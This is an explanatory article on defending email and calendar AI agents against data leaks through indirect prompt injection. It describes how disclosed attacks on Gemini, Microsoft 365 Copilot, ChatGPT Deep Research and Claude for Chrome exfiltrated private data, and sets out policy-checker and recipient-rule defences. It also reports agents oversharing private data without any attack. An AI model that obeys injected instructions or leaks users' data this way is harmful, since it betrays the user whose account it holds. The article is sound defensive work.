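# Limiting what AI agents can disclose when they send messages or change calendars for a user

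## Why an agent with a mailbox and a calendar can be steered

An AI agent connects a large language model, which generates text, to tools that turn some of that text into actions, such as searching an inbox, opening a file, sending a message, or adding a calendar event. An agent that helps with office work usually has standing access to the user's whole account. It also reads mail from strangers, who can write messages that get it to send the user's private data to someone who should not have it. Nobody has yet found a way to train a model so that this never happens, so engineers also place controls outside the model, in ordinary software that checks what the agent is about to do: who would receive a message, where the address came from, what data the message contains, and whether the user asked for it.

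### How the agent works

A language model only produces text, so to send an email it has to write a tool call, which is a request for an application to run a function with named arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes this exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a call, for example to a function that sends email, with values for the address and the body. The application runs the code, then sends the result back to the model, and the model returns either a final answer or more calls. The loop repeats as often as the task requires, and one response can contain several calls.

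The model works only from its context, which contains the tool descriptions, the instructions of the operator (the company that runs the agent), the user's request and the output of every earlier call. For a mail agent, that output includes the full text of other people's emails. The next call the model proposes depends on everything in the context.

Take an assistant that works for a user named Maya. She asks it to send her colleague Ben the public summary of a report and to book a 30-minute review with him on Thursday. The assistant can read her mail, files and calendar, and it has two tools whose effects other people can see:

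- `send_message(to, cc, bcc, body, attachments)`
- `create_event(attendees, time, description, visibility)`

The last argument, visibility, sets who can see the event's details. A call to either tool is an outbound action, meaning that someone other than Maya can see the result. Her request needs one message and one event. The message should have Ben in the "to" field, nobody in "cc" or "bcc", and only the public summary attached, and the event should have Ben as its only guest.

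While searching Maya's inbox for the thread about the report, the assistant also reads an email from someone she has never dealt with. The email contains an instruction to send a copy of the full report, which is confidential, to an outside address. Its author only had to send an ordinary email, and has no password, no access to Maya's files and no connection to the assistant.

### Why the model can't reliably tell an instruction from data

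The stranger's email is untrusted content, meaning text the agent reads that neither the user nor the operator wrote or vouched for. If the assistant follows the email's instructions as though Maya had given them, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model treats the line as part of its instructions.

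The post's title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it can never run the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. As David C explains, a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from material to work on.

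The weakness is hard to remove because it comes from what makes these systems useful. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that people want models because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and that models will follow such instructions no matter who wrote them.

Developers try to mark where each piece of text comes from by wrapping it in tags, such as system, user or tool output. They also train models to use tool output to inform an answer but never to follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activations reflect those tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise from the activations which tag enclosed the text. Then they ran the classifier on text whose style and tag disagreed. Style outweighed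 the tag in one model, where text that sounded like a user but sat inside tool tags registered as 87.6% user and 9.3% tool output.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion about the source and 70% of the time when it measured the most. This is a correlation, but another of their tests suggests that style is a cause. When they reworded injected text to keep its argument but remove its imitative style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

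Better training helps models separate instructions from data, but so far it hasn't produced a boundary between them. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) measured nine models, now old, and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for this. Prompt engineering and fine-tuning failed to create a reliable one without making the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changed the architecture, rotating the vectors that represent data to distinguish them from those that represent instructions. This improved separation scores and made it easier for a model to avoid acting on injected text, but didn't guarantee that it would. Newer models do ignore most stock injections. Ye and colleagues attribute much of that resistance to models having memorised familiar attacks; if so, an unfamiliar attack can still get through.

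OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted by VentureBeat. This is an unproven judgement about a changing technology, but anyone protecting a mailbox today should assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person.

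### What an attacker needs

An agent can obey the wrong person without leaking anything. Willison names three conditions that together allow data theft: the agent can reach private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. An agent that can't see the report can't send it, one that reads only Maya's own words won't encounter an attacker's instructions, and one with no outward channel can't pass on what it finds.

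A mailbox alone meets all three conditions, because it holds private correspondence, anyone who knows the address can put text into it, and it sends mail. A calendar nearly does too, since outsiders can send invitations to it and every invitation it sends carries a description to the guests. Willison advises users who mix tools from different suppliers to avoid the combination. The advice is sound, but following it would rule out a mail assistant, because Maya's request needs a private inbox, other people's messages and a way to reach Ben. Controls outside the model are meant to keep all three while limiting what the agent can send, so that the summary can go to Ben but nothing can go to the stranger.

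Security engineers met a version of this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

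The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who had started it, without any way to keep them apart. The compiler was therefore a deputy that used its own powers for someone who lacked them. His remedy was the capability, a permission that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would not have one for that file.

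Maya's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has her authority over her account, the stranger supplies an address and a request, and the mail server receives a valid instruction from Maya's account. But the compiler took the dangerous file name through a single known input, which engineers could redesign, whereas a request to an agent can appear anywhere in the text it reads, in any wording. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of the confusion, since they can't remove it.

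### The policy checker

The tool-calling loop offers a natural place to do that, because the model can only propose a call and the application has to run it. Between those two steps, engineers can put a policy checker, which is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each call. David C recommends deterministic safeguards of this kind, with no language model in them. When such a checker compares two addresses, the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the stranger's email is.

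*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The crudest way to meet that standard is to forbid all sending after the assistant has read a stranger's email, but then the assistant could not message Ben or set up the Thursday meeting for Maya. A useful checker has to allow those two calls and block the others, and whether it can depends on the information it receives.

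The checker has to inspect every outbound call. If it guards `send_message` but ignores `create_event`, the assistant could still leak the report by pasting it into an event description and inviting the attacker. Tools that don't look like messaging need checking too, because, as Willison notes, any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, can carry stolen data. When one model response contains several calls, the checker has to inspect all of them, not just the first.

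It also has to see the arguments, meaning the values that the application is about to use, because the tool's name doesn't give it enough information. In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues tried a defence in which the model picks the tools for a task before it reads any untrusted content and loses access to the others. They report that this helped a good deal, but that in 17% of their test cases the tools the user's task required were also enough for the attack. Maya's request is such a case, since the same `send_message` tool can send a message to Ben or to the thief.

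Fixing the plan in advance doesn't fully protect the agent either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that decides, before reading anything, to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email. The checker also can't rely on the model's summary of what it is sending, because the text that steered the call can steer the summary too.

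Even complete arguments show only where a message would go and which file would be attached, not who chose the address, how confidential the file is, or whether Maya wanted the message sent. To judge those things, the checker needs records from elsewhere in the system. The controls differ mainly in which records they keep and how much legitimate work they block as a result.

### How researchers measure the controls

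Comparing controls requires testing each one on the same tasks and attacks. Most researchers take these from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings: a workspace with email, calendar and files; the chat service Slack; travel booking; and banking. It has 97 user tasks, such as summarising a day's appointments, and a separate set of attacker goals, such as mailing a security code to an outsider. Each attacked run pairs a user task with an attacker goal from the same setting and plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email body or on a web page. Ordinary code, not a language model, then checks the simulated accounts to see what happened. The first version had 629 such pairs, and version 1.2.2 has 949, according to *Bounded Agents* (2026). The whole increase comes from the workspace setting, where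 the number of attacker goals rose from 6 to 14, the number listed on Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page. That setting now supplies 560 of the 949 pairs, according to *SecOPD* (2026), so the benchmark leans towards cases like Maya's.

AgentDojo is still the common benchmark in 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it in May, and *Jev-Guard* (2026) used it in October to test a guard that checks agents' actions against written policies.

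The two most important measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is scored as achieved, and utility, which is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Researchers usually report utility both with and without an attack under way. A single run can count towards both measures, for example if the agent gives Ben his summary and also sends the report to the stranger.

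Attack success rate and task completion rate can each mislead without the other. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it completes no tasks. In a milder example from *CT0* (2026), a guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the tasks completed in attack-free runs fell from 23 to 13 out of 32.

The scoring also misses some harm. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes the benchmark's security check as counting an attack as successful only if the agent completes the whole attacker goal with the required arguments. One of the travel goals asks the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded a 0% attack success rate for this goal, and found that the agent often did only one of the two. A run that leaked the personal data but didn't book the hotel would count as a failed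 attack.

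## How untrusted text leads an agent to disclose data

The stranger's email can expose Maya's confidential report only if four things happen in order. The text must reach her account, the assistant must read it, the assistant must collect the report, and some action must put the report where the stranger can see it.

The first step needs only an email, or a calendar invitation if Maya's settings automatically add invitations from strangers. The text can then stay in her account for days. Maya triggers the second step with an ordinary request, such as asking what meetings she has tomorrow or where the thread about the report is. To answer, the assistant searches her account and loads whatever matches, including the stranger's text. In the third step, it follows the instructions in that text and opens the full report. In the fourth, it calls `send_message` with the stranger's address.

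The assistant has permission for each of these steps because Maya wants it to read incoming mail, open her files and write to people outside the company. A check on whether it may use each tool would therefore allow every call in the attack. But Maya never agreed to let it combine these steps to send a confidential file to an address that a stranger supplied.

### A calendar invitation that copied out private meetings

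In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, that followed this path through Google Calendar. According to The Hacker News, which quotes Miggo's report, the attacker created a calendar event, invited the victim, and hid instructions in the event's description. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini read the calendar, including the hidden instructions, and followed them. It summarised the victim's meetings for the day and wrote the summary into the description of a new event, while showing the victim only a harmless reply.

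The attacker still had to be able to read the new event. Miggo said this was possible "in many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote "some". Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) lists two settings that would allow it, one that shows the event to other people in the organisation and one that shows it to anyone with the invitation link. The new event would disclose nothing on a calendar that only its owner can see, so a company's risk depends heavily on a setting that few employees check, and Malwarebytes advises companies to review it.

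Miggo also said the attack needed no direct user interaction. The victim never had to respond to the invitation, but did have to ask Gemini about the calendar.

According to Miggo, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the invite's instructions got through because they would have been a plausible request if the user had typed them. They did harm only because Gemini carried them out with its own tools and permissions. Miggo concluded that defences that look for suspicious patterns in text are inadequate against such instructions. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

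If Maya's assistant did the same thing, its call to `create_event` could have an empty guest list and a dull title, with the leaked data in the description. A checker that looked only for outside addresses would find none. Whether the call was an outbound action would depend on the `visibility` argument and on how her company shares calendars by default.

### Invitations that opened a web address

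An earlier study, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), extracted meeting details from Gemini by another route. The researchers used their own accounts to demonstrate 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. Two of the scenarios involved stealing data, while many others had different aims, such as deleting calendar events or opening the windows of a flat with internet-connected controls.

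In one scenario, the researchers sent the victim two meeting invitations with instructions in the titles. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini's answer included a web address with the titles of the day's meetings added to the end. When the user then thanked Gemini, it opened that address in the phone's browser. The attacker's website logged every request, so the attacker received the titles of six meetings. In the other scenario, the instructions were in an email's subject line, and the attacker received the subject line of another email in the same way.

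The attack was set to start when the user said thanks, so that it would get round a guardrail. Gemini's central model, the orchestrator, hands work to separate agents for mail, calendar, phone functions and so on, and only the orchestrator can start an agent. The calendar agent therefore couldn't open the browser itself, but it returned its output, including the hostile titles, to the orchestrator. On the next turn the orchestrator opened the browser, which it was allowed to do. Separating the agents gave little protection because untrusted text could still pass between them.

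Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, based on their own scoring of how easy and how harmful each attack would be. The figure doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed. They also note that blocking invitations from unknown senders won't stop every attack, because the attacker may be a colleague, a spouse or a former friend. Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and responded with more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions.

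### EchoLeak, a leak without a send tool

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and files, had a flaw that let attackers obtain data even though Copilot could not send email on its own. A rule about who may receive messages would therefore not have applied. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the work of Aim Security, whose researchers found it in January 2025.

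The attacker sent an employee one email, worded as ordinary business correspondence to a human reader. That wording got it past a classifier Microsoft had trained to catch injected instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot's search loaded the email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the email's instructions and added an image to its answer, with the private data in the image's web address. The program displaying the answer automatically tried to fetch the image, sending a request that contained the data.

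Two more safeguards should have stopped this. Microsoft filtered outside links from Copilot's answers, but the filter missed links written in an alternative format. The display also blocked images from domains that Microsoft hadn't approved, but one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address on request. The service passed the data to the attacker's server, even though the list of approved domains worked as designed.

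Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025 and disclosed the flaw in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

Copilot had leaked data through its answers before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, reported in February 2024, that let a phishing email make Copilot retrieve data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. The data left only if the user clicked the link, whereas EchoLeak later required no click. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

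Agents that browse the web can disclose data more directly, through the addresses they visit. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers material and writes reports. The attack targeted users who had connected Deep Research to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit an address that contained what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring traffic from its own computers might not have seen it. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

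Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a similar flaw that leaked a user's saved personal information and location. Google's existing protections against leaks through links and images did not cover the browsing tool, but Google has since blocked this route too. In December 2025, OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* recorded another injection flaw, which exposed Gmail, Calendar and Docs data through Google's assistant for businesses. Google patched it after Noma Labs found and reported it.

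All of these were demonstrations by security researchers. They show that untrusted text can lead agents in widely used products to disclose data, but not how often criminals use this method.

### A forged click in July 2026

In a more recent case, an attacker could reach the same kind of data without injecting any text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a click was real. Any other extension in the same browser could therefore forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had let Claude act without asking, because Claude then reads the data silently.

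This attacker needs an extension in the victim's browser, which Maya's stranger doesn't have. Reading data is also only the third step of the path, and something still has to send the data out. But the case matters for any control that allows a call because the user asked for it. If another program can forge the request, the control will approve actions the user never wanted.

### The ways out of an account

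The simplest control is a rule that inspects every call to `send_message` and nothing else. The table shows what it would catch.

| Channel | How private data leaves | Would a rule on sending catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields | The message goes to an address the attacker controls | Yes, if it checks all three fields |
| Attachments | A private file goes out with the message | Only if it checks the file as well as the address |
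| New invitations | Guests receive the event's title and description | No |
| Event descriptions on shared calendars | Anyone who can see the calendar's details can read them, even with no guests | No |
| Edits to events that already have outside guests | The existing guests can see the new text | No |
| Links in an answer | The web address contains the data, which leaves when the user clicks | No |
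| Images and link previews fetched automatically | The data leaves when the program displays the answer | No |
| Pages the agent opens | The request for the page contains the data | No |
| Arguments passed to third-party tools | The company that runs the tool receives them | No |

The "bcc" field needs attention because the other recipients can't see who is in it. Ben could receive a normal message while a hidden copy goes to the stranger.

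Edits to existing events are easy to overlook because an edit may contain only the event's ID and a new description, with no addresses. The checker has to look up the current guest list to find out who would see the change. If Maya had a meeting next week with an outside supplier, an assistant that could edit events could show the supplier the confidential report by pasting it into the description, without inviting anyone new.

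An agent can also disclose data through third-party tools that people don't think of as ways to communicate. A translation service has to receive the text it translates, and a travel site has to receive the traveller's dates. The Hacker News quotes the security company Praetorian as warning that any field, log, database entry or file an agent can write to may become a way to leak data. Whether it does depends on who can later read what the agent writes there.

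Automatically fetched images are even harder to control, because the policy checker described earlier checks only the model's tool calls. In EchoLeak, the answer's text contained the data, and the program displaying the answer sent the data out by requesting an image. Even a perfect check of every tool call would have missed this. Engineers therefore have to treat displaying an answer as an outbound action too, or stop the display program from fetching anything from outside.

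### How often agents follow the attacker

The individual cases show that these attacks can work, but not how often. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, measured success rates on email agents connected to real mail services. Their attacker, like Maya's stranger, knows only the victim's address and can only send email. They filled a victim's mailbox with invented messages, including billing statements, and sent hostile emails to it from a second account. They counted data theft as successful only if the specific sensitive email arrived in the attacker's inbox. This strict test doesn't require anyone to interpret what the agent was trying to do.

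Standard injections, in which an email openly tells the agent to do something else, succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. Wu and colleagues then tried emails that imitated technical notices from the mail system and presented the harmful action as a repair the agent had to finish before it could complete the user's request. These emails succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials (73.54%).

The gap between those figures suggests that tests using only stock attacks can make an agent look safer than it is. An agent can ignore nearly all stock attacks and still follow one written for its specific task. Ye and colleagues' point about memorised attacks may explain part of the gap.

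Wu and colleagues also tested 63 email applications in 870 combinations with different models and mail services. They hijacked every application, and the first success took fewer than two attempts on average. Stealing data was one of the four goals they tested, so not every hijacked application necessarily leaked private mail. The other goals were sending phishing emails from the victim's account, giving the user a false answer, and cluttering or deleting the mailbox.

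To steal data, the agent had to search for a valuable message, create a draft containing it, and send the draft. In 57 of the applications (90.48%), it could do this without asking the user. The other six required confirmation before sensitive operations, which gives the user a chance to stop the theft but does not prevent a false answer. After the researchers reported their findings, 22 vendors acknowledged the risk, and the flaws received 16 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

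A second study, *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of tools. The researchers connected agents to ten tool servers with a total of 122 sensitive tools for email, files, Notion, cloud systems and other services. They used a language model to generate 100 legitimate requests and 50 malicious ones, and to give each malicious request a plausible reason. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 in two agent designs with no added defences. They did 500 attacked runs for each model in each design.

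In the first design, the agent chose each tool after seeing the result of the last one, and attacks succeeded in 90.55% of runs on average. In the second, it wrote a complete plan before starting, and the average fell to 79.05%. Planning lowered the rate for three of the models, most of all for Gemini 3 Flash, from 94.6% to 74.6%. The rate for DeepSeek-V3 rose slightly, from 85.8% to 87.8%. The plan guided the model, but no separate software enforced it.

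Those averages cover all kinds of misuse, including deleting data and disrupting cloud systems. The rates for data theft alone were about as high, ranging from 86% to 95% across the four models in the first design and from 72% to 89% in the second.

I would not apply these percentages to current products, because newer models have replaced some of those tested, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether an attack succeeded.

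 They are better evidence that permission to use a tool, combined with a model's own judgement, was a weak barrier in the agents tested.

### Disclosure without an attacker

An agent can also disclose too much when nobody is attacking it. Suppose Maya asks her assistant to send Ben the public summary, and the assistant, trying to be helpful, adds some figures from the confidential report. Detecting injected instructions wouldn't prevent this, because there are none. A rule that only checks the address wouldn't either, because Ben is the right recipient.

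Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, studied the point where a model copies private information into the arguments of a legitimate tool call. They gave five DeepSeek and Claude models an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a neutral product offer. The models were allowed to see these details but not to pass them on. In most sessions, a memo from an attacker claimed, with varying degrees of pressure, that the details were required. They also varied the privacy rule in the models' instructions, from no visible rule to a strict one that took precedence over any such memo.

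At least one private detail appeared in the arguments in 60 of 120 sessions. Clearer rules reduced leaks, from 20 of 30 sessions with no visible rule to 8 of 30 under the strictest rule. Both DeepSeek models stopped leaking under the strictest rule, but all three Claude models still leaked at least once. Sessions that leaked disclosed an average of 3.25 of the profile's four details.

Most of this is evidence about attacks, since the attacker wrote the memo, but the design also allows a small inference about oversharing. Each model had one session for every combination of pressure level and privacy rule. The lowest pressure level had no memo, only a form with blank spaces for the details. Both DeepSeek models leaked in all six of their sessions without a visible privacy rule, so each must have leaked in the one that also had no memo. Two sessions can't establish a rate, but they show that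 a blank field can be enough to make a model disclose private data when nothing in its instructions forbids it.

The researchers captured the proposed calls on their own computer and sent nothing, so the experiment measures attempted disclosures. A policy checker could also intervene at this point, before a call is sent. Dong and colleagues argue that a checker should be given the source of each piece of data, the purpose of the call and the recipient, because permission to read data doesn't include permission to send it.

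## Rules on who may receive a message or invitation

A recipient predicate is a true-or-false test on every person or address that an outbound action would reach. Maya's assistant needs to write to Ben, but the stranger's attack works only if the assistant writes to someone else. A predicate that allows only Ben's address would therefore stop the attack without examining the text that misled the model.

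Permission to use `send_message` covers any address the model fills in, so the test has to be part of the permission itself.

### Adding a test to a permission

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, define a capability as a pair, Cap[e, φ], where e is a type of effect and φ is a true-or-false test of a call's arguments. The capability covers a proposed call if the tool has effect e and the arguments pass φ. Their system, CapScope, refuses any call that no capability covers.

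They built CapScope for coding agents, so its effects are reading files, writing files and running commands, but the definition also suits mail. For Maya's assistant, e is sending a message and φ is the recipient predicate:

`φ(x) is true when Reached(x) ⊆ Permitted`

Reached(x) is the set of everyone who could read the result of a call with arguments x, and Permitted is the set of people allowed to read it. Reached(x) ⊆ Permitted means that everyone in Reached(x) is also in Permitted, so the test is false if one of ten recipients is not in Permitted.

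Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, break the test into smaller parts. Agenra is a language in which an application writes an agent's permissions before a task begins. A permission matches a proposed call when four conditions hold:

- The action is the one in the permission, such as `message.send`.
- The resource, in this case the recipient's address, is in the permitted set.
- The call contains only argument names that the permission lists.
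- The argument values satisfy any further constraints, such as a number staying within a range.

A proposed call matches a permission if `α′ = α ∧ r ∈ R ∧ keys(x) ⊆ K ∧ χ(x)`. The call contains the action α′, the recipient r and the arguments x. The permission specifies the action α, the permitted recipients R, the permitted argument names K and the value constraints χ.

Agenra treats a message to two people as two effects, and the permissions must cover both. If they cover only one recipient, the checker refuses the whole call rather than sending the message to that person alone. Each effect must also match an entry on two lists, one for what the user allows and one for the most the application allows. Agenra also limits how often the agent can use a permission, as the section on call limits explains.

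The condition on argument names guards against tool fields that the policy's author didn't expect. If a mail tool had an extra field for forwarding copies and the permission didn't list it, any call using that field would fail. A checker that ignored unfamiliar fields would allow the copies to be sent.

### Maya's message and event

The rules for Maya's request could look like this:

```
permitted = {ben@company.example}

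allow send_message(x) if:
    x has no arguments except to, cc, bcc, body, attachments
    recipients = x.to + x.cc + x.bcc
    recipients is not empty
    every address in recipients is in permitted

allow create_event(x) if:
    x has no arguments except attendees, time, description, visibility
    every address in x.attendees is in permitted
    readers = people_who_can_see_details(maya_calendar, x.visibility)
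    everyone in readers is either Maya or in permitted
```

The event rule has to check who can already read the calendar, because people can see an event without being invited to it. In Google's calendar interface, the `freeBusyReader` role lets someone see only when the owner is busy, while the `reader` role lets them see events but hides the details of private ones. Who can read an event's description depends on both the calendar's sharing list and the event's visibility setting.

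Suppose Maya's team has the `reader` role on her calendar and nobody else can see more than her free and busy times. The rules would then give these results:

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Message to Ben with the public summary | Allowed | Ben is the only recipient |
| Message to the stranger with the full report | Refused | The stranger's address isn't permitted |
| Message to Ben with the stranger in "bcc" | Refused | The rule checks all three fields together |
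| Private event with Ben as the guest | Allowed | Only Maya and Ben can see the details |
| Event with Ben as the guest and default visibility | Refused | Maya's team could read the description |
| Event with no guests, default visibility and the report in its description | Refused | Maya's team could read the description |
| Message to Ben with the full report | Allowed | The rule doesn't check what the message contains |

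The rule blocks an event like the one in Miggo's attack on Gemini, which had no guests, but it also blocks a harmless review with Ben unless the assistant makes the event private. The last row shows a leak that no recipient rule can prevent.

When the assistant edits an existing event, the guest list that the checker looks up may be incomplete. In Google's event format, the field `attendeesOmitted` is set to true when the returned event may leave out some guests, for instance because the request limited how many guests to return. The checker should then fetch the full list or refuse the edit.

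### Ways to choose the permitted people

Someone has to decide who may receive messages and invitations. The alternative, a list of forbidden destinations, fails when an attacker uses one that isn't on it. Bouras and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested a list of forbidden actions on coding agents. The injected action took effect in 46 of 75 runs with the list and 47 of 75 with no restrictions. The list made little difference because it covered only familiar hazards, and the injected action looked like ordinary project work.

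**A fixed list** contains addresses that the user or administrator approved in advance. Nylas, which supplies mail connections to software developers, announced such rules for outgoing mail in April 2026 in *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts*. It estimates that most internal agents legitimately write to fewer than 20 addresses. A short list blocks strangers, but it also blocks a new client until somebody adds them. And because the list allows every address for every task, an attack could still make the agent send Ben something meant for Maya's lawyer.

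Allowing a whole **company domain** takes less upkeep than listing individual addresses, because one entry covers every colleague. The domain has to match exactly, though, because a pattern that only checks that the address contains "@work.com" also accepts one ending in "@work.com.attacker.example". Nylas' sample code avoids this by comparing everything after the last @ sign.

An exact match doesn't help if the attacker is inside the company or controls a colleague's account. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, planted an email from an employee asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an address in the company's own domain. A domain rule would have allowed this. Their system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a policy for each task from the user's request and context the developer trusts, and ordinary code enforces the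 policy. If the trusted context includes company addresses, the policy can permit one team's address instead of everyone's. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

Limiting recipients to **existing contacts** is a compromise between allowing a short list and allowing a whole domain. AgentMail, which provides mailboxes for agents, suggests restricting a customer-service agent to existing customers. *NOMOS* (2026) applies a similar rule to payments, requiring that the user has named the recipient or that the account's records already contain them. In one AgentDojo attack, the agent prepared a transfer of zero dollars with details of the user's scheduled payments in the subject line. The NOMOS gate blocked the transfer because the recipient was unknown, without needing to detect the private data or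 the field that contained it.

The safety of a contacts-only rule depends largely on how someone becomes a contact. If Maya's mail program saves the address of everyone who writes to her, the stranger becomes a contact by sending the hostile email. A safer rule would count only people Maya has added herself or already written to. The assistant must also not be able to add contacts without a check, or it could expand its own permissions.

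**Participants in the thread** are a natural choice of recipients for replies. *AgentRedBench* (2026) includes attacks in which the text of an email contains an instruction to reply to an address other than the sender's. As a defence, it recommends taking the destination from the original message's source. Nylas similarly advises developers to use only the addresses in the message's `from` and `reply_to` fields.

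The outside sender fills in both fields. A thread rule keeps a reply to Ben from going to the stranger, but it permits the stranger's address if the assistant replies to the stranger's own email. Maya asked for a message to Ben, so the permission should cover only her thread with him.

Allowing only **people the user named** can block legitimate messages because requests often leave out the address, though this rule seems to match the user's wishes most closely. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) used AgentDojo's travel tasks to test a gate that allowed a call only if its target appeared word for word in the user's request. Only 3 of the 20 requests contained the legitimate target, and utility fell from 76.4% without a defence to 66.6% with the gate. The gate would also block Maya's message, because she wrote "Ben" and the call contains an email address. If the gate accepted any address containing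 "Ben", an attacker could register one.

Yin also had to discard the first run of this test. The gate kept approved targets from one task to the next, and the benchmark's preliminary runs had presented some of the attackers' goals as user requests, so the gate had approved the attackers' addresses before the attacks began. A rule based on the user's words needs a reliable record of which words came from the user, and that record should be cleared when the task ends.

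### An address found during the task

Agenra can turn a name into an address without letting the model choose the address. Before the task starts, the application creates an empty slot and specifies the only lookup that can fill it. Shivakumar and colleagues use the declaration `resolve target: Lookup() -> destination`, which takes the address from the `destination` field of one designated directory lookup. The permission is then written as `message.send(@target)`, which lets the agent send to the address in the slot.

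For Maya, the lookup would fetch Ben's entry from the company directory. Until it succeeds, the slot is empty and the assistant can't send anything. Once it does, the checker compares the exact recipient of each proposed message with the stored address. Even a convincing imitation of Ben's directory entry in the stranger's email can't fill the slot, because it didn't come from the designated lookup.

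The check compares only the addresses. If the model copies Ben's address from an old email and it matches the one in the slot, the call passes. The section on keeping untrusted text from choosing the recipient covers the separate question of where the address came from.

The assistant may look Ben up more than once. A lookup that fails or returns the same address leaves the slot unchanged. If a successful lookup returns a different address or a malformed result, Agenra disables the slot for the rest of the task.

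Disabling the slot is strict, and Maya may have to start again, but nothing goes to a doubtful address. The alternatives are worse because the checker has no way to determine which of two different addresses is right. If it accepted the newest, anyone who altered the directory entry during the task could redirect the message. If it kept the oldest, the assistant might write to a wrong address that the company had just corrected. Letting a later lookup restore the slot would allow a misled assistant to keep trying until it got the address the attacker needed.

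The slot is only as reliable as the directory. If someone has already replaced Ben's address there, every lookup returns the same wrong address and the checker enforces it. The checker also can't detect that the application designated the wrong lookup, such as an address book that outsiders can edit, or determine which Ben Maya meant if her company employs two. Shivakumar and colleagues assume that the application has interpreted the request correctly before it installs the rules.

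### Recipients that a rule misses

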